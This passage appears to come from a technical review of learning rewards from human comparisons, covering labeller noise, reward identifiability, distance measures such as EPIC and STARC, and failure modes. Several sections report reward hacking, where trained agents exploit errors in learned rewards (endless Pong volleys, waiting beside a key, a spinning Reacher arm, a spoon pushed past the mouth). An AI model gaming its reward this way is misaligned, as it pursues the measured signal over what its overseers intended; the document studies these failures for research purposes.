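These faults resemble some human ones. The 10% error rate is at the top of the range that Ibarz and colleagues found, and people do choose inconsistently between similar clips. But every B-Pref labeller starts from the benchmark reward inside the clip, with no allowance for where the agent ends up or for any goal other than the benchmark's.

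More labels reduce the effect of random mistakes but amplify the effect of different goals. If a labeller gives 10% of answers the wrong way round, the other 90% still favour the better clip, and more labels make this clearer. But a labeller who dislikes deaths penalises them every time, so more of her labels strengthen the reward model's penalty for deaths and take it further from the game score. An algorithm can therefore cope with all the labelling faults B-Pref simulates and still produce a passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge.

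### Disagreement between people

People may also disagree. Most methods fit one reward to everyone's answers, as if one person had given them all. Suppose three people in four always choose clip A and the fourth always chooses B. The Bradley-Terry model fits these answers by giving A a reward 1.1 higher than B's, as it would for one person who chose A 75% of the time. The learned reward then represents a firm disagreement as a mild preference. Katz and colleagues avoided this by fitting a separate reward for each driver, which took 100 questions per person.

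Research on language models offers more direct evidence of disagreement. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that people who compare written answers often apply the same principles differently. They also cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. The contractors who penalised deaths in Montezuma's Revenge may have been doing something similar.

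### Changing how people answer

Researchers usually try to improve the fit by choosing a better model of the person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead used the delivery game to test whether they could get people to answer the way a given model assumes. They kept the reward the same and changed only how people used it to compare clips.

In one experiment, some people saw the collected reward next to each clip, others saw the regret, and a control group saw neither. Each group had about 40 people. Showing a number brought people's preferences significantly closer to the predictions of the model based on it, and rewards learned under that model led to near-optimal driving more often. The experiment only tested the principle, because calculating either number requires already knowing the reward.

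Two other approaches don't require the reward during labelling. One is to teach people to calculate collected reward or regret and let them practise with feedback. With ten people in each group, the answers again moved significantly towards the model each group had been taught. Other groups had the same training but then compared clips from a new spaceship game, and only the training in collected reward changed their answers significantly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game was too tiring. The untrained group's answers were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

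The simplest approach was to change the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, the question about outcomes had a small but significant effect, and the one about decisions had no statistically clear effect. Answers to both led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's answers did. But the effect of a question can be hard to predict. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to make people consider where the van ended up, luck included, moved their answers significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

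These groups were small, and the researchers removed 33 of 60 participants from the question experiment and 19 of 49 from the training experiment for failing checks on attention and understanding. The exclusions in the training experiment were uneven, with one person removed from the group trained in regret and nine from each of the others, so the groups may have differed in more than their training. Within each group, almost every pair went to only one person, so the results don't show whether training makes people agree with one another.

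Getting people to follow a model doesn't always improve the learned reward either. Participants trained to judge collected reward followed the partial-return model more closely than the control group did, but the rewards learned from their answers under that model led to near-optimal driving less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial-return model, because answers that follow it may not contain enough information to determine the best policy. In the corridor, someone who judged only collected reward would call all three clips equal, so her answers would contain no information about where the goal was.

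## What do comparisons leave undetermined, and how is a learned reward tested?

Even if a person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and can answer any number of comparisons, more than one reward function can fit her choices. Some differences between those functions have no effect on a trained agent, while others determine whether it walks or falls over. Testing the learned reward on more comparisons can fail to reveal the same differences.

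### Constant shifts and episode length

Imagine a robot with two ways of moving. It can walk, earning 0.1 points a step for 100 steps, or it can sprint, earning 0.5 points a step until it falls after ten steps and the episode ends. Now subtract 0.1 points from every step:

| | Walk | Sprint and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step clip, original reward | 1 | 5 |
| Ten-step clip, shifted reward | 0 | 4 |
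| Whole episode, original reward | 10 | 5 |
| Whole episode, shifted reward | 0 | 4 |

In ten-step clips, sprinting leads by 4 points under both rewards, so a labeller's answers fit both equally well. But an agent trained on the original reward should walk, while one trained on the shifted reward should sprint and fall. Subtracting more than about 0.056 points per step is enough to make sprinting and falling score higher than walking over a whole episode. If every episode lasted 100 steps whatever the robot did, the shift would take 10 points off every policy and leave their ranking the same.

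Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their 2017 experiments so that the endings could not reveal the task to the agent. For example, a robot that earns points on every step can learn to stay upright because falling ends the episode, and with it the points. In the robot tasks, they replaced these endings with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, which the agent had to learn about as it did the rest of the task. In Atari games, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so that play looked like one continuous episode. When the labels were synthetic, they replaced the ending with a penalty in every game except Pong.

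The change also made the unknown constant harmless. They had shifted the learned reward to an average of zero, so every below-average step had a negative reward. In a game that can end, an agent playing below that average could get a higher total reward by losing quickly.

Comparing clips of different lengths would help determine the constant, since adding it to every step's reward changes the total of a 20-step clip twice as much as that of a ten-step clip. Extending clips past the end of an episode with zero-reward steps, as Knox and colleagues suggest, works in the same way. Without such comparisons, the designer has to choose the constant. Bewley and colleagues set either the lowest or the highest estimated return to zero, so that all the rewards in their trees have the same sign. The agent then gains by prolonging an episode if the rewards are positive, or by cutting it short if they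 are negative.

### How much better?

Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another. A labeller who never makes mistakes prefers a clip worth 11 points to one worth 10, and a clip worth 100 points to one worth 10. Her two answers look the same, although the second gap is 90 times the first.

The reward model has to infer how much better one outcome is than another from comparisons with outcomes of intermediate value. Suppose a coin is worth 1 point and a delivery 50. If a labeller prefers a delivery to one coin, that shows only that the delivery is worth more than 1 point. If she also prefers a delivery to 49 coins, but prefers 51 coins to a delivery, the delivery must be worth between 49 and 51 points. A clip of one or two seconds is unlikely to contain 49 coins, so she may never see the pairs needed to narrow the range this far.

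An agent needs to know how much better one outcome is than another when the results of its actions depend on chance. Suppose it can take 10 points for certain or toss a fair coin for a prize or nothing. If the prize is 11 points, the toss is worth 5.5 on average and the agent should take the 10. If the prize is 100 points, the toss is worth 50 on average and the agent should toss, even though the order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases.

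Mistakes can help here. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller picks an 11-point clip over a 10-point clip only 73% of the time. If researchers asked her the same question many times, they could work backwards from the share of her answers that favour the better clip:

gap = log(share / (1 − share))

A gap of 1 point can be recovered from a share of 73%. But a gap of 10 points produces only one mistake in about 22,000 answers. No realistic dataset would be enough to tell that gap from one of 90 points, so large gaps still have to be inferred from smaller ones. Most pairs also get a single answer, so the reward model can only estimate these shares by pooling similar pairs.

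The calculation also depends on people making mistakes in the way the model assumes. If a labeller presses the wrong key 10% of the time however obvious the choice is, she picks the better clip 90% of the time in both pairs, and the formula gives a gap of 2.2 points for each. Two plausible noise models can also give gaps of different relative sizes. Under the logistic curve, the gap for a clip that wins 99.9% of the time is 6.9 times the gap for one that wins 73% of the time, but it is only about 5 times as large if the errors follow a normal distribution.

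### Potential-based shaping

Two rewards can look very different at every step and still lead to the same behaviour. To construct such a pair, give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the change in potential to every step:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor. Researchers call this potential-based shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are best.

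The van in the corridor from the last section shows why. Its original reward is −1 for every move. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 1, a move towards the goal now earns −1 + 1 = 0, and a move away earns −1 − 1 = −2. If the van moves away and comes back, the two changes in potential cancel, so it still loses 2 points. Over a whole episode, all the changes cancel except the potential at the start and at the end. The potential at the start doesn't depend on the policy, and the potential at the end must be zero. Every completed delivery from the same starting cell therefore gains the same amount.

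These shaped rewards are also the van's optimal advantages. In a deterministic environment, the optimal advantage function is the original reward shaped with V\*, the optimal value of each state, as the potential, so an agent can safely train on exact advantages.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step is also a kind of shaping, but only in a task that never ends, where a potential of c / (γ − 1) in every state produces the shift. If episodes can end, this potential breaks the rule that the final state has a potential of zero, and the shift can change the best policy, as it did for the sprinting robot.

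### What unlimited comparisons would settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable after an unlimited number of comparisons. They assumed that the labeller compares totals of discounted reward, and that a reward can depend on the state, the action and the next state. "Noisy" in the table means that mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known reliability:

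| Comparisons | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy, between clips of any length | Rewards for steps that are impossible in this environment |
| Noisy, between whole episodes | Rewards for steps the agent can never reach, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Error-free, between clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps, the overall scale, and in some environments more |
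| Error-free, between gambles over whole episodes | Rewards for steps the agent can never reach, the overall scale, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state |

Comparing clips reveals more about a labeller's reward than comparing whole episodes, because clips can start and end anywhere. In the corridor, the original reward gives a total of −2 both to a clip of two moves towards the goal and to a clip of two moves away from it. The shaped reward gives them 0 and −4. A labeller's answers about those clips would show which reward she was using, while her answers about complete deliveries that all start from the same cell would not.

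Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the rate of mistakes indicates how much the rewards of two clips differ. Multiplying the reward by any positive number leaves error-free comparisons of clips unchanged, and other changes may too. In the worst environments, Skalse and colleagues could rule out only changes that reorder the rewards of single steps or move a reward to or from zero. Error-free choices between gambles, such as 10 points for certain or a coin toss for 100, also provide the missing information about the size of differences.

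Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent trains and works in the same environment, because all the remaining rewards have the same best policies. Noisy comparisons between clips or whole episodes are enough to determine those policies, but error-free comparisons between clips are not enough in some environments.

These results describe a best case, because they assume unlimited answers, the right noise model, and comparisons between clips of every length, including comparisons of a single step with an empty clip. Skalse and colleagues left limits on clip length to future work. Their result for clips therefore doesn't apply to the usual method, in which all clips have the same length and the constant stays unknown.

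Moving to a new environment makes the ambiguity more serious. Suppose a step leads to place A or place B with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for each place have the same average as rewards of 10 for A and −8 for B. In a new environment where the step leads to A 90% of the time, the averages are 1 and 8.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data depend only on the expected return of each action, the learned reward can be almost anything wherever the new environment behaves differently. Comparisons based on regret, with luck averaged out, are data of this kind. So if people judge decisions, as Knox and colleagues' results suggest, their answers may contain less of the information needed for a new environment than the table implies.

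### Held-out comparisons

The easiest way to test a learned reward is to keep some comparisons out of training and count how many the reward predicts correctly. This requires no benchmark reward and no new agent. Human error limits the score. Ibarz and colleagues' contractors made enough mistakes that even a perfect reward would agree with only 90% to 95% of their answers.

Accuracy depends only on which clip the reward predicts will be preferred, so a reward that gives the preferred clip a 51% chance scores the same as one that gives it 99%. Cross-entropy loss also depends on the strength of each prediction. If the clips have equal length, a constant shift in the reward changes neither measure, so the sprinting robot's two rewards would get identical scores on any such test.

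The larger problem is that the test clips come from behaviour people have already seen. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a test set can only show that a reward is accurate on the distribution the set was drawn from, and that training an agent on the reward necessarily changes that distribution.

#### Low error and a bad policy

For example, a warehouse robot might repeatedly choose between an aisle and a shortcut through a glass door. The true reward is 1 point for the aisle and −10 for the shortcut. The learned reward correctly gives the aisle 1 point but gives the shortcut 2. In the recorded behaviour, the robot took the shortcut once in 1,000 choices.

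The learned reward is wrong by 12 points on the shortcut, which makes up 0.1% of the choices, so its average error is 0.012 points. If a test pairs single choices at random, about 99.8% of the pairs don't involve the shortcut. But an agent trained on this reward takes the shortcut every time and earns −10 instead of 1.

Requiring a lower average error doesn't solve the problem in general, because the same mistake will fit under any positive limit if the shortcut is rare enough in the data. A low error combined with known coverage can give a guarantee. For the shortcut to look better than the aisle, the errors in their learned rewards must total at least 11 points. If at least 0.1% of the data shows the shortcut, such a mistake adds at least 0.011 to the average error, so an average error below 0.011 rules it out. The required accuracy depends on how often the rarest action that could do damage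 appears in the data, and nobody knows this for a game played from pixels.

Regularisation is a common precaution. The agent pays a penalty, with weight λ, for choosing actions that are unlikely under a reference policy, such as the one that produced the recordings. For a single choice with the standard penalty, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(learned reward / λ)

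The shortcut has a reference probability of 0.1% and a lead of 1 point in the learned reward. With λ at 1, the robot takes it 0.27% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is too weak and the robot takes it 96% of the time. If the learned reward had given the shortcut 11 points, the robot would take it 96% of the time even with λ at 1, and the average error would still be only 0.021. Regularisation therefore protects against such errors only if the penalty is strong compared with the largest error. But a strong penalty also holds back rare actions that really are better.

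### Correlation with the benchmark reward

In a simulator, researchers can compare the learned reward with the benchmark reward directly, but the average numerical difference between them is a poor measure. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues note that doubling a reward can change its values a lot without changing how it ranks policies. Flipping the sign of a tiny reward barely changes its values but reverses the ranking.

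Correlation avoids both problems because positive scaling doesn't change it, while reversing a reward's sign does. Constant shifts don't change it either, so step-by-step correlation wrongly treats the sprinting robot's two rewards as identical. Shaping can cause the opposite error by making two equivalent rewards look quite different at each step.

Correlating the returns of whole episodes removes most of the effect of shaping, but not if episodes start in different states. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a point that moves along a line towards a target. One reward was given only at the target, and the other added shaping based on distance. The two were equivalent, yet their returns had a correlation of only about 0.37.

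#### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore shaping as well as scale. It has two steps, and the first removes the shaping from each reward. For every state s, let m(s) be the average reward for a step from s, with a random action and a random next state. The adjusted reward for a step from s to s′ is

adjusted reward = R + γm(s′) − m(s) − γ × (average of m over all states)

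If shaping has raised the reward for leaving a state, m(s) has risen by the same amount, and subtracting it cancels the change.

The table below applies this to a robot that earns 1 point whenever it ends a step on its charging dock. The shaped version gives the dock a potential of 2. With γ at 1 and both states equally likely, m is 0.5 everywhere for the original reward. For the shaped reward, m is 1.5 off the dock and −0.5 on it.

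| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the dock to off the dock | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Off the dock to the dock | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| The dock to the dock | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The dock to off the dock | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |

EPIC's other step draws a sample of steps from a chosen distribution, called the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards:

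distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The dock's two rewards have a distance of 0. Without the adjustment, their correlation would be 0.83 and their distance 0.29.

EPIC comes with a guarantee. Gleave and colleagues proved that an agent trained perfectly on the learned reward loses at most an amount proportional to

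K × distance / (1 − γ)

where K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the steps that the best policies for the two rewards take. If one of those policies is certain to take a particular step at some moment, and that step makes up 0.1% of the coverage distribution, K is at least 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the bound by another 100. The distance has to be extremely small before this guarantees much.

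Their experiments show what happens when coverage is poor. A simulated point had to go round a wall to reach a goal, and all the learned rewards came from synthetic data. The researchers also wrote a reward called Mirage, which matches the benchmark reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it pays more than at the goal. For each reward, they measured the distance to the benchmark and trained fresh agents:

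| Reward | Distance, coverage from random actions | Distance, coverage from random and expert behaviour | Benchmark return of fresh agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

When the coverage distribution came from random actions, Mirage looked closer to the benchmark than the reward learned from comparisons did, although agents trained on Mirage did far worse. Random actions rarely took the point to the spot where Mirage was flawed. Mixing in an expert's behaviour brought the sample closer to that spot and exposed the flaw. But Gleave and colleagues had put the flaw there themselves, and a researcher who doesn't know where a reward is wrong can't choose the coverage distribution to expose the error.

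#### Later distance measures

EPIC's adjustment pairs states at random, including pairs that no single step could connect. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. The paper's measure, DARD, uses the environment's actual transitions instead.

STARC, a family of measures, also ignores how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC lacks this guarantee because its bound depends on the size of the rewards, which heavy shaping can make large while that gap stays small.

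In tests on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC. The proofs assume a finite number of states, and estimates are rougher in continuous tasks. For a simulated arm reaching for a target, the estimated STARC distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of zero, because sampling noise always adds to the distance. The estimated distance was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite reward, so the order was still correct.

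Work on such measures continues. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) again starts from EPIC and its invariance to scale, shift and shaping.

### Training a fresh agent

The most direct test is to freeze the learned reward, train a new agent on it, and measure that agent's benchmark return. The agent has to be new because the original one learned alongside the reward and may never have visited the places where the reward is wrong. In the maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, the method that learned from demonstrations trained a policy alongside its reward. That policy's benchmark return was −5.4, close to the best possible, but new agents trained on the finished reward averaged −27.3.

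This test takes a full training run, and usually several, since results vary between runs. A low score may mean that the reward is bad or that the learning algorithm failed to maximise a good one. Training another agent on the benchmark reward with the same algorithm helps to separate these explanations, but not conclusively, because a correct learned reward can still be harder to learn from than the benchmark reward.

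An agent can also score well when its learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Testing in a changed environment can catch some of these errors. In the maze, the researchers moved the wall and trained agents again, and the reward learned from comparisons still produced good returns.

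Outside a simulator, researchers usually have no benchmark reward to compare a learned reward with. They can still compare the learned reward's ranking of runs with a person's ranking, as the trajectory alignment coefficient does. Gleave and colleagues also suggest measuring the distances between many learned rewards and looking for clusters. They argue that a reward is more likely to be right if several methods produce similar ones. This argument is weaker when the methods share training data, as the near-identical reward networks of Driss and colleagues did.

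## How do learned rewards fail?

Learned rewards often fail because training moves the agent towards whatever has the highest predicted reward, and where there are few or no human comparisons, a very high prediction is often an error.

This can happen even when the reward model's errors average to zero. Suppose a robot has a gait worth 2 points per step, and the reward model predicts this value exactly because it was trained on many clips of the gait. The robot could also make 1,000 unfamiliar movements, all worth nothing. The model's predictions for these are correct on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 1,000 predictions will typically be about 3.2, so an agent that searches thoroughly will give up the gait for a worthless movement. If an agent tries only ten of the movements, the highest prediction will typically be about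 1.5, and it will keep the gait. A reward model that works with a weak learning algorithm can therefore fail with a stronger one.

This is reward hacking, like the cheetah that slides along on its back, but here the loophole is in a network's predictions, so nobody can find it by reading a formula.

### Labels from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues had this problem when they collected every comparison at the start of training. In their Atari version of the test, a synthetic labeller supplied 5,500 answers per game. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

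Their explanation is that the agent meets different situations as it improves. An untrained Pong player misses constantly and hardly ever scores, so early comparisons probably contain plenty of information about misses and very little about scoring. If the learned reward is −1 for a miss and 0 for everything else, an endless volley earns 0, the most any policy can get. The reward model may still have been quite accurate about the play in its training clips.

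Later labels can correct this, but only if the agent sometimes scores. A clip of under two seconds from an endless volley looks like competent play, so a labeller comparing two such clips will rate them equally. For her choice to show that scoring matters, one of the clips must contain a point.

### Frozen rewards in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent. For each of their nine Atari games, they took the reward model from the best run with synthetic labels, froze it, and trained an agent from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with online feedback in any game, even though a fixed reward should be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the runs they plotted for these three games, the predicted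 reward rose while the true score collapsed.

They attribute some of the loopholes to timing. The learned rewards followed the score more closely over 1,000 steps than over 25, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if picking up a key is worth 1 point, clips of the pickup usually show the steps just before it too, so the reward model might give 0.2 points to each of the five steps before the pickup and nothing to the pickup itself. A normal run still earns 1 point in total, but an agent that stops just short of the key and waits for 100 steps earns 20 points.

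With online feedback, a loophole like this should not last. Once the agent spends much of its time standing next to the key, the labeller starts to see clips of it standing there. A synthetic labeller rates these clips equal to other clips without points and worse than clips with points, and both answers lower the reward for standing there. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples chosen to fool it, with the agent finding the examples in this case.

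Labellers can only correct a loophole if the agent uses it often enough for it to appear in the sampled clips. The labelling schedule in these experiments works out at roughly 50 pairs per 100,000 steps early in training and about five pairs, or ten clips, at the end. Ten random clips have a 65% chance of including a behaviour that takes up a tenth of the agent's time, but only a 10% chance of including one that takes up a hundredth.

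#### What online feedback did not fix

Ibarz and colleagues concluded that online feedback effectively prevented reward hacking in Atari games, because they found persistent hacking only with frozen rewards. But even with online labels, the score sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. A temporary exploit is harmless in a video game but could damage a real robot.

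Corrections from people also took longer to arrive. The synthetic labeller answered after every 100,000 steps, while the human annotators labelled clips about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps.

Online labels also can't correct a reward that the labeller agrees with, such as the penalty for deaths that made the agent passive in Montezuma's Revenge. In Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that has to surface, but it never learned to do so in any version of the experiment. The researchers had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, which the agent could more than offset by staying down longer and shooting more enemies. The comparisons also didn't convey how much more a full load of rescued divers was worth than the enemies.

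Finally, the conclusion is about the agent in training, not about whether the reward model is safe to reuse once the labelling stops. The frozen-reward experiments show that reusing it was unsafe in three of the games.

### Rewards that work for only one agent

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of failure in more detail. They learned rewards for Half-Cheetah from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, which a synthetic labeller answered with Bradley-Terry errors. They kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied the original agent's total training from one million to eight million steps. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five new agents on each.

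More training between rounds of labels gave the original agent a higher benchmark return but gave fresh agents a lower one. McKinney and colleagues suggest that this depends on which clips were labelled. The labels arrived in 50 rounds, and the original agent trained for about 20,000 steps between rounds in the shortest version and 160,000 in the longest. In the longest version, the agent was soon running well, so most of the labelled clips showed high-reward behaviour. In the shortest version, the clips covered every level of skill. A fresh agent starts by twitching on the ground, so it needs a reward that scores slightly better twitching above slightly worse twitching. The original agent was already past that stage by the time the reward model specialised in good running.

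The finding is in tension with the selection rules that favour clips from the current policy, since a dataset made up mostly of late clips may be useless to an untrained agent. The better choice depends on the project's goal. Someone who needs only one working policy can keep the original agent and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues argue that this amounts to learning a policy, with the reward function only a helpful intermediate step.

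#### A grid with two rooms

McKinney and colleagues' second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided into an inside and an outside room with a narrow gap between them. The agent earned its reward by staying inside, so its clips contained little information about the outside room, and a single reward network sometimes predicted very high rewards there. Some fresh agents trained on single networks did substantially better than the original ones, but almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every fresh agent did at least as well as its original. The ensemble barely affected the original agents, so testing only those agents would not have shown its benefit.

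In the example of the 1,000 unfamiliar movements, averaging five networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.45. The highest prediction for a worthless movement then drops from 3.2 to about 1.4, which is below the 2 points for the gait, so the agent keeps the gait. But if the networks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the highest prediction is still about 2.5 and the agent abandons the gait. Averaging near-identical networks, like those Driss and colleagues found in their navigation task, would offer little protection.

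In a smaller grid of 10 by 10 cells, however, longer training did not significantly hurt the fresh agents, which did slightly better than the original ones. The learned reward did get worse as measured by its EPIC distance from the benchmark, which increased after 400,000 steps, but this did not affect the new policies. McKinney and colleagues caution that their benchmark rewards were very simple and that the Atari failures may have a different cause.

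### Causal confusion

A reward model can also fail even when it has plenty of labels and predicts new comparisons well. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied learned rewards that depend on features that accompany success without causing it, a problem they call causal confusion. Their three main tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, and two assistive tasks in which a robot feeds a person or scratches an itch on the person's arm.

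The runs for comparison came from a policy trained on the benchmark reward, with random actions mixed in at rates from 0% to 100%. A synthetic labeller compared every possible pair. Sets of 40, 120 and 324 runs produced 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, so even the largest dataset contained only 324 different runs. The researchers tested each reward on 1,770 comparisons from 60 separate runs, then trained policies on it for a million steps. These are the averages over three training runs with the largest dataset:

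| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on benchmark reward | Learned return of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the learned reward gave a higher return to the policy that failed than to the one that succeeded. The learning algorithm therefore hadn't simply failed to maximise a good reward, since a good reward would have given the successful policy the higher return. More data helped with feeding, where 780 comparisons had led to 6% success, but made little difference to the other two tasks.

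#### Spoons and spinning arms

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The model could therefore learn that reward increases as the spoon moves in that direction, rather than as it gets closer to the mouth. The two rules agree until the spoon reaches the mouth, but after that the first rule rewards the robot for continuing past the mouth and behind the person's head. Almost none of the recorded runs went there, so the test comparisons could not reveal the mistake.

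The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, high speed went with slightly higher reward, so the model learned a slight preference for it. A small preference can become important when an agent takes the feature far outside its usual range. If a model gives 0.01 points per unit of speed and the recorded speeds go up to 10, speed adds at most 0.1 points in the data. An arm spinning at 500 gains 5 points, which could easily outweigh the reward for reaching the target.

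Tien and colleagues found these mistakes with saliency maps, which show how much the predicted reward changes when each input changes slightly. In the feeding task, the map showed a nearly constant reward for moving the spoon forward. A correct reward would have changed sign once the spoon went past the mouth.

*Goal misgeneralisation* is a related failure in which the agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, so even a perfect learned reward would not prevent it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of to the coin.

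#### What made it worse

Tien and colleagues varied the experiment to see what makes causal confusion more likely:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** Removing inputs such as joint speeds, which don't affect the benchmark reward, greatly improved the Reacher policies. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.
- **Missing inputs.** When the reward model for feeding could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. Success was 4%, compared with 97% when the model could observe everything relevant. A policy trained on the benchmark reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the policy itself did not need that information.
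- **Labelling errors.** A labeller with Bradley-Terry errors got fewer than 3% of answers wrong, but the policies became much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.
- **Complicated conditions.** A scratch counted only if the tool touched the right place, had moved since the last contact and did not press too hard. The model had all the information it needed to work this out but did not learn the rule. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added an input that said whether a scratch had occurred.

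Larger reward networks did not reliably help either. In one comparison, a larger network matched the benchmark more closely than a smaller one where there was data, but less closely elsewhere. On the recorded behaviour, its EPIC distance from the benchmark was 0.21, compared with 0.23 for the smaller network. On the behaviour of the trained agents, the distances were 0.71 and 0.60.

The reward was easier to learn in Half-Cheetah. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward scored its own poor policy above the good one, but with 52,326 it scored the good one higher. The policy trained on this better reward still performed badly, which Tien and colleagues attribute to the reinforcement learning algorithm. They think the true reward was easy to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the inputs.

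#### Two remedies that did not work

Penalising the agent for leaving the recorded behaviour made the results worse when Tien and colleagues tried it. They trained a separate network to distinguish recorded steps from the agent's steps, then subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar ones, testing four strengths from 0.01 to 10. This network did not change while the agent trained, so the agent could exploit its errors as well.

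Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons as training continued. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, had the synthetic labeller compare them with one another and with the recorded runs, and trained both networks further. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still did badly. They call this a preliminary exploration, and a different schedule might have worked. Still, the result shows that online feedback's success in Atari games doesn't automatically carry over to other tasks.

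### Early labels and narrow behaviour

Continuing to ask people for comparisons also becomes less useful if the agent's behaviour stops varying. If the reward model has overfitted to the first answers, the agent may never produce a clip that contradicts them.

One remedy is to make the reward model forget by resetting it, as Heo and colleagues do. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) describes a more selective method. Before each round of reward training, it tests every network in the ensemble on the newest comparisons, which none of them has trained on, and resets those that do poorly. The reset networks also help keep the ensemble varied, so disagreement among its members remains a useful sign of uncertainty.

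Another remedy is to make the agent's behaviour more varied. PB² does this by training several policies with a bonus for behaving differently from each other. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single agent with a bonus for reaching states that the reward model rates highly but the agent has rarely visited. It also selects pairs of clips that show clear movement in different directions. On six simulated manipulation tasks, SENIOR needed less feedback and learned faster than five earlier methods.

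#### Bonus or penalty?

Researchers use disagreement within an ensemble in opposite ways, as a reason to explore a behaviour or to avoid it. Suppose three reward networks rate a familiar gait at 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and an unfamiliar movement at 6, 2 and 1:

| Way of combining the predictions | Familiar gait | Unfamiliar movement |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Lowest prediction | 1.9 | 1.0 |
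| Average minus half the variance | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Average plus the standard deviation | 2.1 | 5.2 |

An agent trained on the average prediction tries the unfamiliar movement. It stays with the gait if it is trained on the lowest prediction instead, or on the average minus a multiple of the variance. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes both penalties for language models and notes that using the lowest prediction can hurt performance because it is so cautious. In the example above, the unfamiliar movement might really be worth 6 points, and the cautious agent would not try it.

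The acrobatic flight method instead adds a bonus where the networks disagree, and Nabail and colleagues' planner does the same until the labelling budget runs out. A bonus makes sense while someone is still comparing clips, because it leads the agent to produce clips that would settle the disagreement. Once the reward is frozen, the same bonus would direct the agent towards the predictions most likely to be wrong, and nobody could correct them. A penalty is then safer, although it can't help when all the networks make the same mistake.

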